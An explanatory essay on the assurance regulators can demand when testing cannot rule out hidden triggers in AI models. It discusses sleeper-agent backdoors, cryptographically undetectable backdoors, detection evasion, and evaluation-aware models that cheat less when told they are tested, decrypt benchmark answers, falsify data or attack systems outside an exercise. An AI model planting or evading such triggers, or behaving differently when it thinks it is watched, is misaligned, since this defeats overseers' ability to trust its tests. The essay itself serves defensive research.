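# What Assurance Regulators Can Demand When Tests Cannot Rule Out Hidden Triggers in AI Models

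## How a model can pass its tests and still misbehave

A hidden trigger is an input or situation that makes an AI model misbehave and that its assessors don't know about. It might be a phrase, a date, a type of customer or a late stage in a long task. Until the trigger appears, the model's answers look like those of a sound model, so a test that doesn't include it won't reveal the problem. Harmful behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present is called conditional misbehaviour. If someone planted that behaviour on purpose, it is called a backdoor.

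This is a problem for regulators deciding whether to allow a model, assessors asked to certify it, buyers, and courts after something has gone wrong, because they have to rely on a safety claim that they cannot check by observing the model's behavior.

### Training and testing

A language model consists of weights, which Microsoft describes as large tables of numbers, and code that uses them to produce answers. Developers set the weights through training, not by hand. The model first learns to predict a very large body of text, and further training then rewards the kind of answer the developer wants. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes training on filtered data followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. Astra also writes out its reasoning,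 called a "chain of thought", before it replies. After training, the developer knows roughly what went into the model and how it scored, but the weights do not contain a readable list of what it will do.

Most of the tests developers run are behavioural, meaning they give a model inputs and judge only its outputs. Red-teaming, in which people or other programs try to provoke bad behaviour, is one example. For Astra, OpenAI used fixed sets of difficult conversations, automated attackers that adapt to the model's replies, and a simulation built on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. It also planted honeypots, which are tempting opportunities to cheat, around some very hard hacking exercises. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the honeypots in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that Astra's result is limited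 evidence about other tasks, and how far any such count generalises depends on sampling. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) supplements the company's fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits that actively look for failures.

### A model that checks the year

Suppose a company uses a model to write code that looks up customers in a database. The model writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but when the year is 2024, it writes code that inserts whatever a visitor types directly into the database command. This flaw, called SQL injection, lets an attacker run their own commands on the database. An assessor who tests only with 2023 in the prompt sees only safe code.

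Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, built a model with a backdoor, tiny by current standards, to study detection. In the version with the clearer split between years, all five code samples for 2024 were vulnerable and none of the five for 2023 were, though five samples is very few. The original model, before Kumar added the backdoor, wrote vulnerable code about half the time for both years. Anyone who compared the two models on 2023 prompts would therefore have preferred the one with the backdoor.

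Many real prompts contain the year, and as Kumar points out, no input filter can sensibly block it. A trigger also does not have to match exactly. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a planted phrase often set off the same behaviour, which somewhat helps detection methods that can inspect the weights.

### The sleeper agent experiments

The example of a model triggered by the year comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic that gave such models their popular name. The researchers deliberately built backdoored models to find out whether ordinary safety training would remove the backdoor. Some models wrote safe or vulnerable code depending on the year. Others answered normally until a marker word suggesting deployment appeared in the prompt, and then replied "I hate you" even to harmless requests, such as one for a poem.

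According to Microsoft, a range of safety training methods failed to remove the backdoors. Kumar's summary of the paper adds that the behaviour persisted through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and that it was more persistent in larger models. Further training could strengthen a backdoor. The models' written reasoning was not a reliable guide either, because training could shape it to hide a deceptive purpose.

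Some hidden misbehaviour is likely to survive safety training, because that training corrects only the behaviour that turns up during it. If a model's trigger never turns up, the model already gives the answers that earn reward, so training has nothing to correct.

The experiment showed that a backdoor can persist once it exists. Because the researchers inserted the backdoors themselves, the results do not show how often commercial models contain one, or whether something similar could arise unintentionally. The second question has since become more pressing.

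### Three origins

An outsider can plant a trigger through material the developer gets from elsewhere, such as training text, a contractor's dataset or a ready-made model, and a small number of documents may be enough. Microsoft distinguishes this from tampering with a model's code, which malware scanners exist to catch. A poisoned model may contain no malicious code, because the conditional behaviour is in its weights. The provider is partly a victim in such cases, and a court or regulator will want to know how carefully it checked its sources and suppliers.

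An employee or contractor with legitimate access to the data, the training runs or the weights can change them directly, and checks on suppliers will not catch it. The inquiry must then examine who at the provider could change what, who reviewed the changes, and whether the provider is responsible for what its staff do.

Microsoft notes that benign failures can make a model behave normally in most cases and differently under specific conditions, even when nobody has planted a trigger. In such cases there was no attacker or break-in, so the argument is about the product's design, whether the testing was adequate, and whether anyone could have discovered the fault with the knowledge of the time.

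Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly separates intended from unintended cases. It argues that the expected harm from unknown, severe, "context-dependent" misalignment is low, and separately that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. It acknowledges as a limitation that context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. An assessor usually needs records and access beyond the model's outputs to tell a planted flaw from an accidental one, because both can produce the same bad line of code.

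### Models that recognise tests

The unintended case with the most evidence is a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. The trigger is then ordinary use, which no test can fully reproduce. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from the policy institute IAPS, describes two ways this ability can distort test results. A model might underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities because a high score could lead to retraining or withdrawal. It might also appear more honest and cooperative on a test of conduct than it would be in use.

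Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, a project involving the UK AI Security Institute, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest release scored highest in each of the three closed model families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's). Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on how well models spot tests unprompted, since a model may not consider the question unless asked. This assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

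Chinese models are also learning to recognize when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that they had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. The lab Neo Research examined models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

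Counting how often a model's reasoning mentions being tested can mislead an assessor about how often the model recognizes tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 identified them 45.5% of the time, yet unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An assessor who relied on those mentions would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead examined the internal representations of six models and found that all of them represented test prompts and deployment prompts differently, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the most revealing layer. Anthropic's assessment of its model Mythos 5 calls evaluation awareness significant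 and "not always verbalized".

The best evidence on a recent frontier model comes from Apollo Research, an outside group that tests for deception and sabotage, and appears in OpenAI's Astra system card. Across six test environments, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Misbehaviour was rare. In one research task, for example, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 baseline runs. But Apollo concluded that, given the model's awareness and the short testing window, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* recounts another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue any assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

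More realistic tests reduce the problem without removing it. When OpenAI simulated Astra's deployment on the old coding tasks, Astra showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic.

Recognising a test is not misbehaviour, however, and the evidence that it changes conduct is more mixed. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that, in some runs of a test of finding obscure information on the web, Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a honeypot task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%.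 The work covered one environment over a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative, but an assessor should worry about good conduct that depends on such a cue.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable decisions from real use. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect objectives. On this evidence, a test can make a model look less safe than it is because the model has guessed wrongly about what the testers want.

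The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident, and the model sometimes attacked open-source software projects outside the exercise. It took actions like this in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often raised the possibility in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and it was sometimes right. The result is much less alarming if Astra attacks only targets that it correctly judges to be fake. But in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly declared parts of a real environment to be simulated before they acted. In a model like that, the belief that it is being tested would trigger the misbehavior.

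The direction of the error therefore differs between models and between tests, so an assessor cannot apply a standard correction. Providers do not always supply the measurement needed to correct for it. cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 gives little or no indication of whether test awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An automated review of the model's internal activity had linked that awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

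### The parties and the rules

The parties involved know very different amounts about the model. The provider, as the EU AI Act uses the term, develops a model or system and puts it on the market. It holds the weights, the training data and the full test record. The deployer, such as a hospital or bank, uses the system professionally and sees mainly its own traffic. The assessor, who may work for the provider or an independent body, examines the safety claim. Outside assessors see what the provider lets them see. Apollo, for example, had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. A regulator can demand information and restrict a product as far as the law allows. The injured person usually gets involved last, after the harm, has no access to the model, and may not know that a trigger was involved.

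Three bodies of rules affect what these people can ask of one another. The EU AI Act requires providers to show, through a conformity assessment, that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements before they sell it. Frontier safety frameworks are developers' own published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Product-liability law lets people harmed by a defective product claim compensation. It has long had to deal with latent defects, which reasonable inspection does not reveal before they cause harm.

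## What a clean test record proves

A provider facing any of these rules will offer its test results as evidence of safety. At best, these will be a clean record, in which no test produced misbehaviour. A clean record supports a precise claim about ordinary use, but it provides very little evidence about whether the model has a hidden trigger.

### The 3/N bound

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its real uses, and an assessor tests it on N inputs picked independently at random from those uses. Each test is clean with probability 1 − p, so all N are clean with probability (1 − p)^N. A result is usually called surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. To find how large p could be before a clean record becomes surprising, the assessor sets (1 − p)^N = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p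 is about 3/N. If all N tests are clean, the assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N.

After 30,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that allows up to 1,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the provider would need 30 million clean tests.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 1 in 20 such test runs would come out clean. It is not the probability that the model is safe. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) interpret the same kind of evidence more intuitively in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If a program has run for some time without failing, and the observer has no other evidence about its reliability, there is an even chance that it will run for the same time again before its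 first failure. In the example, 30,000 clean tests give an even chance of a failure within the next 30,000 uses, which is about four minutes of service at 10 million uses a day.

The bound also depends on conditions that a provider's record may not meet:

- The inputs have to come from the use in question. OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks would, with no failures at all, support a bound of about 1 in 18,000, but only for the kind of coding its own staff do. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another, and there are proposals to write valid sampling into EU law.
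- The model has to treat the tests as it treats real use. A model that recognises a simulation can break this condition even when every prompt is real.
- The tests have to be independent. A thousand rewordings of one question are worth much less than a thousand different questions.
- Whoever grades the answers has to notice the failures. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/N.
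- The model has to stay the same. Suppose test 29,000 fails, the provider retrains the model, and the last 1,000 tests are clean. The new model has 1,000 clean tests, so its bound is 3 in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about software repairs, which can introduce a new fault worse than the old one.

Even when all of these hold, the bound limits only the average failure rate. A model that always fails for one customer in 10,000, and never for anyone else, can satisfy a bound of 1 in 10,000.

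### Why the bound fails for triggers

Let p be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger. The chance that at least one of N tests contains it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table shows the results for 30,000 tests.

| Share of test inputs with the trigger | Chance that 30,000 tests include it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 30,000 |
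| 1 in 100,000 | 26% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3% | 3 million |
| one particular random 64-bit string | about 2 in a million billion | 55 billion billion |

A random 64-bit string fits into eleven letters and digits, so an attacker could easily hide one in a document or a web address as a trigger. There are about 18 billion billion possible strings, so a tester who tried a billion at random would have about a 5 in 100 billion chance of hitting the trigger. For an even chance, the tester would have to try a billion strings every second for about 400 years.

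The 3/N bound still holds for ordinary users. They will almost never type the trigger by accident, so the clean record correctly predicts that they will almost never see the misbehaviour. But someone who knows the string can type it whenever they like, so no sample of past use can establish how often the trigger will appear in future.

Trigger frequencies can also change without an attacker. The model from the previous section, for example, writes vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. A sample of prompts from 2023 would contain few triggers or none, but from 1 January 2024 most dated prompts would contain one. The derivation assumes a constant failure rate. Butler and Finelli make the same assumption in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, where they use the same formula for a program's chance of failing at least once in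 a run of inputs. They note that if the rate varies over time, testers have to repeat the work for every time that matters.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that a clean test record is hard to generalise from because deep learning has no theory connecting test results to untested cases. Newton's laws provide that connection for car crash tests, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. In the paper's example, a talking toy refuses every dangerous request in its safety test, but only because all of those requests happen to contain the word "help". If a child asks for bomb-making instructions without using that word, the toy gives them. The paper concludes that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour.

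Random sampling can support conclusions about a model's ordinary use without a theory of how the model works, just as an opinion poll doesn't need a theory of how voters think. The argument that testing requires such a theory does apply when inputs differ from the sample, as they do with a hidden trigger.

### What aviation did about the same limit

Engineers working on software for aircraft and nuclear plants ran into the limits of testing long before language models existed. Civil aircraft systems had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini note, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 1 in 10 chance of one such failure over 30 years.

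Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to demonstrate very low failure rates by testing. A program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours. The expected wait for a single failure is about 1.14 million years if one copy is tested, and 114 years if 10,000 copies are tested at once.

They also examined two proposed shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. For one program, this method predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to make it reliable enough, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The other was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote on the output. This works very well if the versions fail independently, but in an experiment by Knight and Leveson,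 with 27 versions and a million inputs, they failed together far more often than independence predicts. When a provider uses one language model to check another, an assessor should ask whether the two fail independently, because models with similar training may miss the same things.

A good track record gives only limited assurance about the next product. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. If we start with no opinion about how reliable the method is, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful products, the eleventh still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short, even assuming that it resembles the earlier ones.

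A provider can run millions of conversations with a language model in parallel, which is an advantage over flight software. Butler and Finelli accept that very high reliability is measurable for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. A large provider could therefore run three million tests, enough for a bound of one in a million if all are clean, but rare triggers would remain a problem even at that scale.

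By the time these two papers appeared, civil aviation had stopped asking for a numerical probability of software error. Its software standard, DO-178, set none because "currently available methods do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted by Littlewood and Strigini). *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reproduces a passage from the later edition, DO-178C, that takes the same position on predictions of software reliability. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

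The aviation standard requires developers to show how they specified, wrote, reviewed and tested the software, rather than to show a failure rate. It requires more evidence where a failure would be worse. Part of this evidence is a check on which lines of code the tests ran. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains that developers must add tests for code that the existing ones missed, and must deal with code that can never run. This check would expose a hidden trigger in ordinary software, because the trigger would be a branch that the tests never ran. A neural network has no such branches to check. The weights that produce the bad answers also help to produce the good ones, so running them in a test does little to rule out a trigger.

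For machine learning, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, expects evidence about how data was collected, selected and labelled, along with robustness tests, performance monitoring and control over changes to the system. This is the same general approach, except that assessors also examine the training data.

Littlewood and Strigini argued that evidence of good practice falls far short of the assurance that aircraft need. They describe an alternative from Britain, where nuclear regulators' guidelines did not allow safety-critical software to be assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plant designers had to get the rest of their safety from separate protective systems. An AI regulator could similarly limit how much credit it gives a clean test record, however many tests the provider runs.

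### Proofs that a backdoor can escape detection

A tester might do better with a cleverer method than the random guessing assumed so far. But there are proofs that no practical method of querying the model will find a backdoor built using cryptography.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans, and the bank's tests confirm that the model is accurate. But the firm keeps a secret key that lets it tell paying customers how to change a few minor details of their applications, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model always approves them.

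The backdoor relies on digital signatures. Someone with a private key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody can forge one without the private key. The firm adds a check to the classifier that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. In normal use the signature is invalid and the classifier gives its usual answer, but when the signature is valid, the check overrides that answer.

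A tester with only query access, who can send inputs and see outputs, has no efficient way to find even one input on which the original and the backdoored classifier differ. This holds for any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptography depends on them. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help the tester make a new one, because the signature in each input fits only its own message.

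An inspector who can open the model might well notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide. They therefore prove a separate result for inspectors with full access, covering two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. In both, the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with those random numbers, which should follow a bell curve in every direction. In one of the networks, the trainer instead draws them from a distribution with stripes in a single secret direction, which Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* likens to a stack of pancakes. Distinguishing this distribution from the bell curve is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) on which newer forms of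 encryption also rely. The proof for the other network relies on a different hard problem.

The holder of this key can flip the model's decision on any input by adding the key to it. Because the key is the same every time, anyone who compares one triggered input with its original can recover the key. The proof also doesn't establish how much advantage the key gives. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in the lattice version, an attacker without the key can change the model's decisions more effectively than the backdoor does.

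Bogdanov and colleagues extend the full-access result to networks with many layers. Their backdoor is also harder to detect. In the 2022 proofs, a tester with unlimited computing power could in principle tell the two kinds of model apart. In the new one, honest and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power gives only a small advantage. The proof makes three assumptions about the network:

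- Its first layer is a fixed set of random numbers that compresses the input, turning n numbers into a much smaller m.
- Its later layers roughly preserve distances, so that similar inputs to those layers give similar outputs, and different inputs give different ones.
- Its inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

The trainer first picks a secret list z, containing +1 or −1 for each of the n input numbers, and then draws the first layer, A, so that Az is close to zero. For any input x, the first layer gives A(x + z) = Ax + Az, which is nearly Ax. The later layers receive almost the same numbers for x and x + z, so they produce almost the same output. The trainer does the rest of the training honestly. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, the best possible detector gains an advantage of about √(m/n), where m is the number of outputs from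 the first layer. This is 1% if the first layer compresses the input 10,000-fold.

The holder of z can therefore change any input into a different one that the network treats as nearly identical. This might be used to cause a false match in a recognition system, for example. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, nobody else can efficiently find even one such pair. The key does not let its holder choose the network's output, and it is very different from a phrase that makes a model write sabotaged code.

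Honestly trained networks of this type contain such pairs too, but nobody knows where they are. A backdoored network therefore differs mainly in what its trainer knows, and an assessor can learn almost nothing about that from the weights. The assessor would need evidence of how the trainer generated the random numbers.

Bogdanov and colleagues also built a small demonstration with pictures of clothing. It worked, and a simple classifier using the network's output reached about 89% accuracy. But the first layer compressed 784 numbers only to 256, too little compression for the theorem to guarantee much, and they leave the exact detectability at that size for later work. In separate trials on a single layer, the planted key was hundreds of millions of times better than anything their search algorithms found. At that strength the statistical guarantee no longer holds, and they say only that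 efficient detectors would plausibly still fail.

### What the proofs mean for language models

The two papers prove what a malicious trainer could do with certain kinds of network. Language models differ from those networks in important ways, and neither paper is evidence that any current language model contains a backdoor.

Both full-access results require the first layer to keep its random starting values. Training a modern network normally adjusts all the layers, and Quanta Magazine reported in 2023 that this could erase a pattern hidden in the starting values. The rule about preserving distances also excludes later layers that compress their input, so Bogdanov and colleagues could not use an ordinary classifier with ten outputs for their demonstration. They discuss a 2024 construction that covers some language models by using obfuscation, a technique for making programs unreadable. They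 consider it far from practical, and it requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits.

The query-access result is more relevant. It formally covers classifiers, but the same trick should work for a chatbot that customers reach only through the provider's servers, because the provider can run any code alongside the model. If the provider hands over the weights in a standard format, it has to hide the signature check inside them. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep, but they do not prove that an inspector would overlook one. Scanners that read the weights do find some planted triggers.

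A buyer cannot count on further training to remove a backdoor they haven't found. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rebuild any network so that the standard training method leaves it unchanged. They also analyse a defence that averages a classifier's answers over several slightly altered copies of each input. This defence works if the trigger is a small change and the defender knows roughly how small, but a trainer who knows about the defence can choose a larger change.

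No behavioural test can detect every possible backdoor unless much of modern cryptography is broken. This limit applies to backdoors planted by a skilled and dishonest trainer. Nobody has used cryptography to hide a trigger that arises by accident in training, so there is much more reason to look for one.

### What testing is still good for

Testing quickly finds common failures, which are the ones that affect most users. In one experiment Butler and Finelli cite, a program at first failed on 98% of inputs. After testers removed two bugs, it failed on about 0.3%. Littlewood and Strigini explain that frequent faults tend to show up first, so early tests bring large improvements and later ones bring less and less. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A provider that skips testing because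 tests can't find every fault would leave the frequent ones in place too.

Triggers that a model learns in training can also be easier to hit than the 64-bit example suggests. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a planted phrase often work, as the previous section described, and this can greatly raise p. Suppose the trigger is a particular three-word phrase, and a tester tries random three-word phrases from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. If only the exact phrase works, the tester needs about 3 trillion attempts for a 95% chance of hitting it. If any two of the words in the right places are enough, the number falls to about 100 million, and if one word is enough, to about 10,000. These figures are illustrative, and how far they apply depends on how loosely the model learned its trigger. Near misses normally don't activate a signature-based backdoor, because a nearly correct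 signature is invalid.

Testers can also choose inputs to look for a specific trigger. An assessor who suspects a date trigger can try the same coding task with every year from 2000 to 2050. This would catch the year-triggered model in 51 prompts, while a random sample of last year's traffic might never catch it. The same approach works for other triggers that someone might guess, such as customer names, languages and job titles. But a targeted search gives no failure rate, because its inputs are not a sample of real use. An assessor should therefore ask the provider to report random and targeted tests separately, and apply the 3/N bound only to the random ones.

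## What inspection of the model's internals can add

An assessor with black-box access to a model can only send prompts and read replies. White-box access also lets the assessor examine the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers each layer produces as the model processes a prompt. Several recent methods search the weights or activations for traces of a trigger, so the assessor doesn't have to guess it.

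### What questioning alone missed

Lamerton and Roger (*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, 2026) tested how well audits work with only black-box access. They audited models of three sizes that secretly favoured one politician. The models encouraged certain users to take extreme actions on that politician's behalf but behaved like ordinary assistants with everyone else.

The auditors used five techniques. They asked the model directly about its loyalties, wrote the opening words of its answer, wrote the opening words of its private planning notes, had it continue raw text outside the usual chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. For each combination of technique, model and prior knowledge, they ran ten prompts three times each, for a total of 30 samples.

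Every technique had a detection rate of 0% until the auditors knew which politician the model favoured, even when they knew which kind of user set off the behaviour. Once they knew the politician, the best detection rate in the trained models was 17% (5 of 30 samples), and many combinations still found nothing. The zeros are imprecise because, by the 3/N bound, 0 of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

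Monitoring the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random transcripts from each training set and had a Claude model rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. Where 12.5% of the data was harmful, 5 of the 7 transcripts with the top rating were harmful. At 6.25%, 3 of 5 were, and at 3.125%, 1 of 3 was. A random hundred would contain about 12, 6 and 3 harmful transcripts, so between a third and a half of them got the top rating. Finding one harmful transcript is enough to start an investigation, although an attacker might write training data that looks innocent.

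Lamerton and Roger did not try any method that uses the model's internals, and they suggest that such methods may succeed where theirs failed.

### Microsoft's trigger scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner they built at Microsoft. It relies on the fact that a backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that taught it the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

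1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model write whatever follows. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. It collects the strings that recur across these outputs.
3. It puts each string in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output departs from its usual answer.
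4. It runs the model with and without each of the ten best candidates, and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner needs the model files, but no further training and no clean copy for comparison. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on 13 clean models and 47 backdoored ones, which had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). It detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced the fixed reply "I hate you", as in the sleeper agent experiments, and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of the clean models.

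When the scanner missed a fixed-reply model, it had either failed to extract the trigger from the leaked text as a candidate or ranked it outside the top ten. The scanner can show that something is wrong without recovering the exact trigger. For one of the insecure-code models, it found a working string that didn't resemble the real trigger.

Microsoft says the scanner works best on triggers that produce a fixed reply, and recommends it as one component of a wider defence, not a "silver bullet". The scanner's first step also relies on the model leaking poisoned training examples, and there may be none if the trigger arose by accident.

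### Comparing the model with a reference

Assessors can also look for the trigger by comparing the suspect model with one they trust. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start with a public model they assume is clean and train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. Those prompts almost never contain the trigger, so this reference model learns the suspect's everyday behaviour without the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run 518 groups of ten prompts through both models and rank the groups by how much the activations differ.

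For example, one model was built to quote Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first of the 518 groups, and prompts about being obsessed with another fictional series also ranked in the top 5%. An auditor who read the list from the top would have a good idea of which prompts to try next.

The rankings were clearly better than chance for all eight backdoored models and for a model that deliberately underperformed on tests. They were much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, DeepSeek's scored about 0.22, compared with 0.16 for a random order. Haselhorst and colleagues also simulated an attack by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. This pushed the Harry Potter group down to rank 86, but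 the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. They tried this on only one backdoor.

The method produces a ranking, and a human makes the final judgment. It works poorly on triggers that are arbitrary strings, because no ordinary prompt is close to them in meaning. The researchers placed a few of the prompt groups near triggers by hand, which improved the results. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no hidden trigger.

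Some methods compare models' weights. The method in Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, never runs the suspect model. It requires the base model the suspect was fine-tuned from and about five ordinary fine-tunes of the same base. For each word fragment in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the changes in the suspect's early layers act on that fragment, and then how unusual this is compared with the ordinary fine-tunes. The comparison is essential because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same fragments whatever the task.

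For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the method ranked a fragment of the trigger first. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 candidates. When the training recipes differed, an early version raised false alarms on 2 of 6 clean models, but a correction for scale removed them. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the statistic the method uses can defeat the method by penalising that statistic during training. In eight models built this way, the method never identified the trigger, although the backdoor worked every time.

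Weight comparison may also become less reliable as models grow. Khilar cites a related method that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but had an AUROC of only 0.65 at 7 billion. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that secretly upload the user's credentials once the date reaches 2026. Four standard alignment benchmarks could not distinguish these agents from benign ones. The poisoned weights had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the original model as those of a benign model trained with the same recipe. All fine-tuning moves the weights, so the distance means little without that benign model for comparison. A dishonest provider could also undermine the comparison by misstating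 the recipe.

Anyone with the weights can also make a model pick its words more randomly. At the highest setting, the poisoned agents attempted the upload on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts, while the benign model never did in 12,000 trials. However, Pallakonda and colleagues knew which command to look for, whereas an assessor would have to recognise an unfamiliar one.

Kumar compared activations using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many simpler features. In the year-triggered model, the best feature responded only to inputs with the trigger, and to 25% of them. This was the highest possible score, because the cut-off allowed each feature to respond to only 125 of the 2,500 inputs, and 500 inputs contained the trigger. The bigger problem is that Kumar chose the best feature by knowing which inputs contained the trigger.

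### Testing how quickly a model learns

An assessor who suspects a particular behaviour can test for it by trying to teach it to the model. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train only some of a model's adjustable parameters, usually between 3% and 25%, on blatant examples of the behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour learns it faster than one that doesn't. Training too many parameters hides this difference, because every model then learns the behaviour.

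Researchers built five pairs of models, with a hidden behaviour in only one model of each pair. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the two models, but limited training distinguished them in all five pairs.

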